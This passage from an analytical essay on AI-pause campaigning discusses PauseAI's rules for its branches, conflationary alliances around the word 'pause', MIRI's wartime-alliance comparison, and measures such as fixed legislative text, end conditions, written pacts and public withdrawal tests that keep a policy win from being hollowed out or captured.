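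Public pressure can also produce an empty win, in the sense used in the example. Companies that fear angry voters may pay for safety work that looks good to outsiders instead of technical work that would reduce the danger but is hard for outsiders to judge.

Transformer's article ends by arguing that organising need not lead to violence. Organising gives angry people something useful to do, and decades of climate campaigning have not led to the attacks on oil executives that some might have feared. But a movement that relies on anger needs careful speakers. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut them down.

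### PauseAI's safeguards

PauseAI also wants mass support, but with a fixed demand and rules for its members. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a long funding appeal from mid-2026 by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, makes the case for this approach. It starts with a politician who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes most of it, but does nothing because acting would hurt her politically and none of her voters have raised the subject. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with its position but needed more public support.

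In da Rui and Fournes's account, experts supply the arguments and PauseAI supplies the voters. PauseAI demands a pause because a movement needs something simple to organise around, but da Rui and Fournes treat a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would switch to a better one. They argue that even without a pause, organised voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy pass.

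They agree that a mass movement can drift, and describe several rules to prevent it:

- Each national branch runs its own campaigns but has to accept PauseAI's values, public positions and code of conduct.
- The central organisation can withdraw a branch's licence to use the name.
- Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national team, which passes important ones to the central communications director.
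- PauseAI publicly breaks with anyone who advocates violence and refuses to ally with them.

These rules are sensible protection against a takeover of PauseAI itself. But most of them date from a reorganisation that began in December 2025. When the appeal came out, the central team had not finished taking control of the branches' websites and social media accounts. PauseAI US is also a separate organisation with a similar name, and few voters will know the difference.

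The greater weakness is that a movement can lose control of its cause even if it keeps control of its organisation. A senator can use public anger about AI to pass a different bill without PauseAI's permission. To prevent that, PauseAI relies on the policy organisations that draft laws and on supporters who would recognise a bad one. Both would have to act quickly during negotiations, when a branch may have only a few hours to decide whether to support an amendment.

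### Alliances built on a vague word

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a conflationary alliance as one that forms because people use the same word for different things they value. The confusion helps the alliance grow, since each extra meaning brings in more members. The alliance also tends to resist clarification, because a precise definition would split it.

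The idea came from about thirty conversations that Critch had between 2008 and 2018. He asked people who said they were conscious to describe what they meant, usually for one to three hours. He remembers 17 different answers, including being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and knowing where one's limbs are. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. Nearly everyone still thought consciousness was valuable, perhaps because each person used the word for whatever they valued in their own mind.

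This is weak evidence about politics. Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory, and one reviewer voted against the article because of its method, though they found the concept useful. The conversations suggest that people can agree on a word without knowing that they disagree about its meaning. They do not test whether vagueness makes an alliance last longer, which matters more for a campaign.

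"Pause" may well be such a word. PauseAI uses it to mean a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer describing the February march also asked for a pause, but compared the mood to "a collective intake of breath" and said the placards were not against technology. "Slowdown" is vaguer still. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that several AI executives support a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei's version would give outside evaluators an office, an access badge and a company laptop while Anthropic continued to train new models.

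However, not every broad alliance is conflationary. A farmer and a surgeon who want landmines banned for different reasons still want the same rule. One way to tell whether an alliance is conflationary is to write the rule out in full and see who leaves. If most members stay, they disagreed only about reasons, but if half of them leave, they were using the same word for different policies.

*Conflationary Alliances*, a shorter follow-up, describes a constant tension between clarifying what the word means and keeping everyone together. Its modest solution is to tell members openly that "many people here might mean a different thing". Members who know this in advance are less likely to feel betrayed later, but they still won't know whose meaning will end up in the law.

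### Alliances between enemies

Researchers at MIRI are more hopeful about partners who distrust each other. Their draft treaty to halt AI development would need the United States and China, and MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to wartime alliances in which an urgent threat made rivals' older quarrels less important. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan.

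The comparison is meant to explain why governments would accept high costs. The Second World War took more than 40% of American economic output at its peak, and MIRI expects a halt to be much cheaper. The comparison also distinguishes MIRI's treaty from agreements that keep weapons away from terrorists and hostile states, because under the treaty nobody could build superintelligence, including the governments that signed it.

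MIRI acknowledges that people may not see AI as a clear, external or beatable threat. Countries can also be slow to unite against a threat they share. In August 1939, Britain and France failed to agree on an alliance with the Soviet Union, which signed a pact with Germany instead. They became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A list of alliances that did form makes cooperation look easier than it was, and waiting for a superintelligence to attack could be fatal. Governments also have a stronger motive to build AI than to let in an invading army, since they could gain enormous power from AI if they think they can stay in control.

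Such alliances also tend to break up once the danger has passed. China's civil war resumed within about a year of Japan's surrender, and the Cold War soon divided the other victors. A pause would have to hold for years, perhaps decades, and the better it worked, the less urgent the danger might seem. MIRI concludes that partners should plan for the end while they still need each other. In 1944, while still at war, the Allies met at Bretton Woods in the United States to design the postwar financial system.

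### Measures that could keep a win on course

Limiting what a coalition will accept is likely to lose it some support, but the worked example shows that this can be worthwhile. Suppose the broad campaign commits itself to a precise text, which lowers its chance of winning from 20% to 14% but changes the split of outcomes if it wins to 60% intended, 25% empty and 15% captured. Its expected value rises from 4.5 to 7.4, and the chance of ending in capture falls from 5% to 2.1%. The standard deviation barely changes, rising from 28 to 29, because good results have become more likely. Campaigners should therefore aim to reduce the chance of harmful results, not the spread itself.

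#### A fixed text

Past campaigns support a fixed text more than any of the other measures. New Zealand's voters and the landmine campaigners saw the details before they committed and mostly got what they wanted, while supporters of Prohibition who hoped to keep beer did neither. The lobbying studies also found that diversity helps among groups that had already agreed on a bill or a comment. But the Australian republicans lost with a precise proposal, and Chile's voters rejected two such proposals.

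The text also has to allow for technical change, since Leicht is right that a limit based on today's models will soon be out of date. It could fix the purpose of the halt and the procedure for updating the limit, and let a regulator set the limit itself. For example, the regulator might be free to tighten the limit but need a vote in the legislature to loosen it. That would make it harder to weaken the limit quietly, but also harder to correct one that proves too strict.

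#### Conditions for ending the halt

A condition such as "until it is safe" does little to determine when a pause ends unless the law also names who decides, what evidence they need and what happens if they cannot agree. Past halts provide little evidence that stated conditions work. How long earlier bans lasted depended more on the politics around them than on their end dates, and no large study compares halts with clear conditions to halts without them.

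The main argument for setting conditions early is that members have more reason to compromise before they win. People who want time for research and people who never want superintelligence will not agree on when a pause should end, but they might agree on a procedure that prevents either side from ending or extending it alone.

Conditions can also determine when a halt begins. Some AI safety researchers would start it when tests show that a system has a dangerous ability, such as being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Companies would give up nothing until then, so more people might support the law, and safety researchers could study more capable models in the meantime. But the tests might miss the ability, or the halt might come too late.

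#### Written pacts

Members can promise each other in writing how they will behave during negotiations. In January 1942, the Allies pledged not to make a separate peace with their enemies, and the leading powers kept the pledge. AI groups could similarly promise to consult a member before endorsing a bill that drops the clause that member most wants. At present, a union could accept job protections in exchange for staying silent about frontier models, or a safety group could accept a pause that did nothing for workers.

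A pact between campaign groups could not be enforced by a court, as South Africa's constitutional principles were, so it would depend on the groups' reputations and on whether they expected to need each other again. Transformer reports a suggestion that AI groups meet regularly to find a common aim, but it also reports that many people doubt they would find one. A pact about conduct might be easier to reach, since the groups would not need to share an aim.

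#### An organisation that stays

Someone has to monitor how officials apply a law after public attention fades. The landmine campaign has done this for more than two decades by reporting on each country every year. This is only one case, and most governments supported the ban, but the American railway commission's slow drift toward the railways' interests suggests what can happen when regulated companies follow a regulator's work more closely than the public does.

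Lack of money is the obvious obstacle for AI campaigners. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In mid-2026 it had enough to continue only until October, and then it got news of a donation that would add about two months. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so an organisation that plans only a few months ahead could close before the regulator wrote any rules, while the companies would still have lawyers working for them. Supporters who want to improve the result of a win, as well as make one more likely, could therefore do a lot of good by funding campaigners' work after a law passes.

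#### Public tests for withdrawing support

A group can announce in advance which terms would make it oppose a bill that carries its own slogan. For a pause, it might ask these questions:

- Can any company continue to train more capable models under an exemption, and who grants it?
- Does the law limit what companies develop, or only what they sell?
- Does it cancel stronger state laws?
- Does the limit take effect soon enough to cover the systems that the group is worried about?

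The landmine campaigners showed that refusing exceptions can work, even when it means losing the United States. In a closer example, Senator Blackburn withdrew from the compromise on state AI laws after groups she had hoped to satisfy objected. In both cases the objectors mattered to the people drafting the text. A small group whose support nobody needs may change nothing by leaving, and a large one may split over whether a bill has failed its test. Groups should still publish their tests before anyone drafts a bill, because people who have spent years on a campaign will be tempted to call almost any law a victory.
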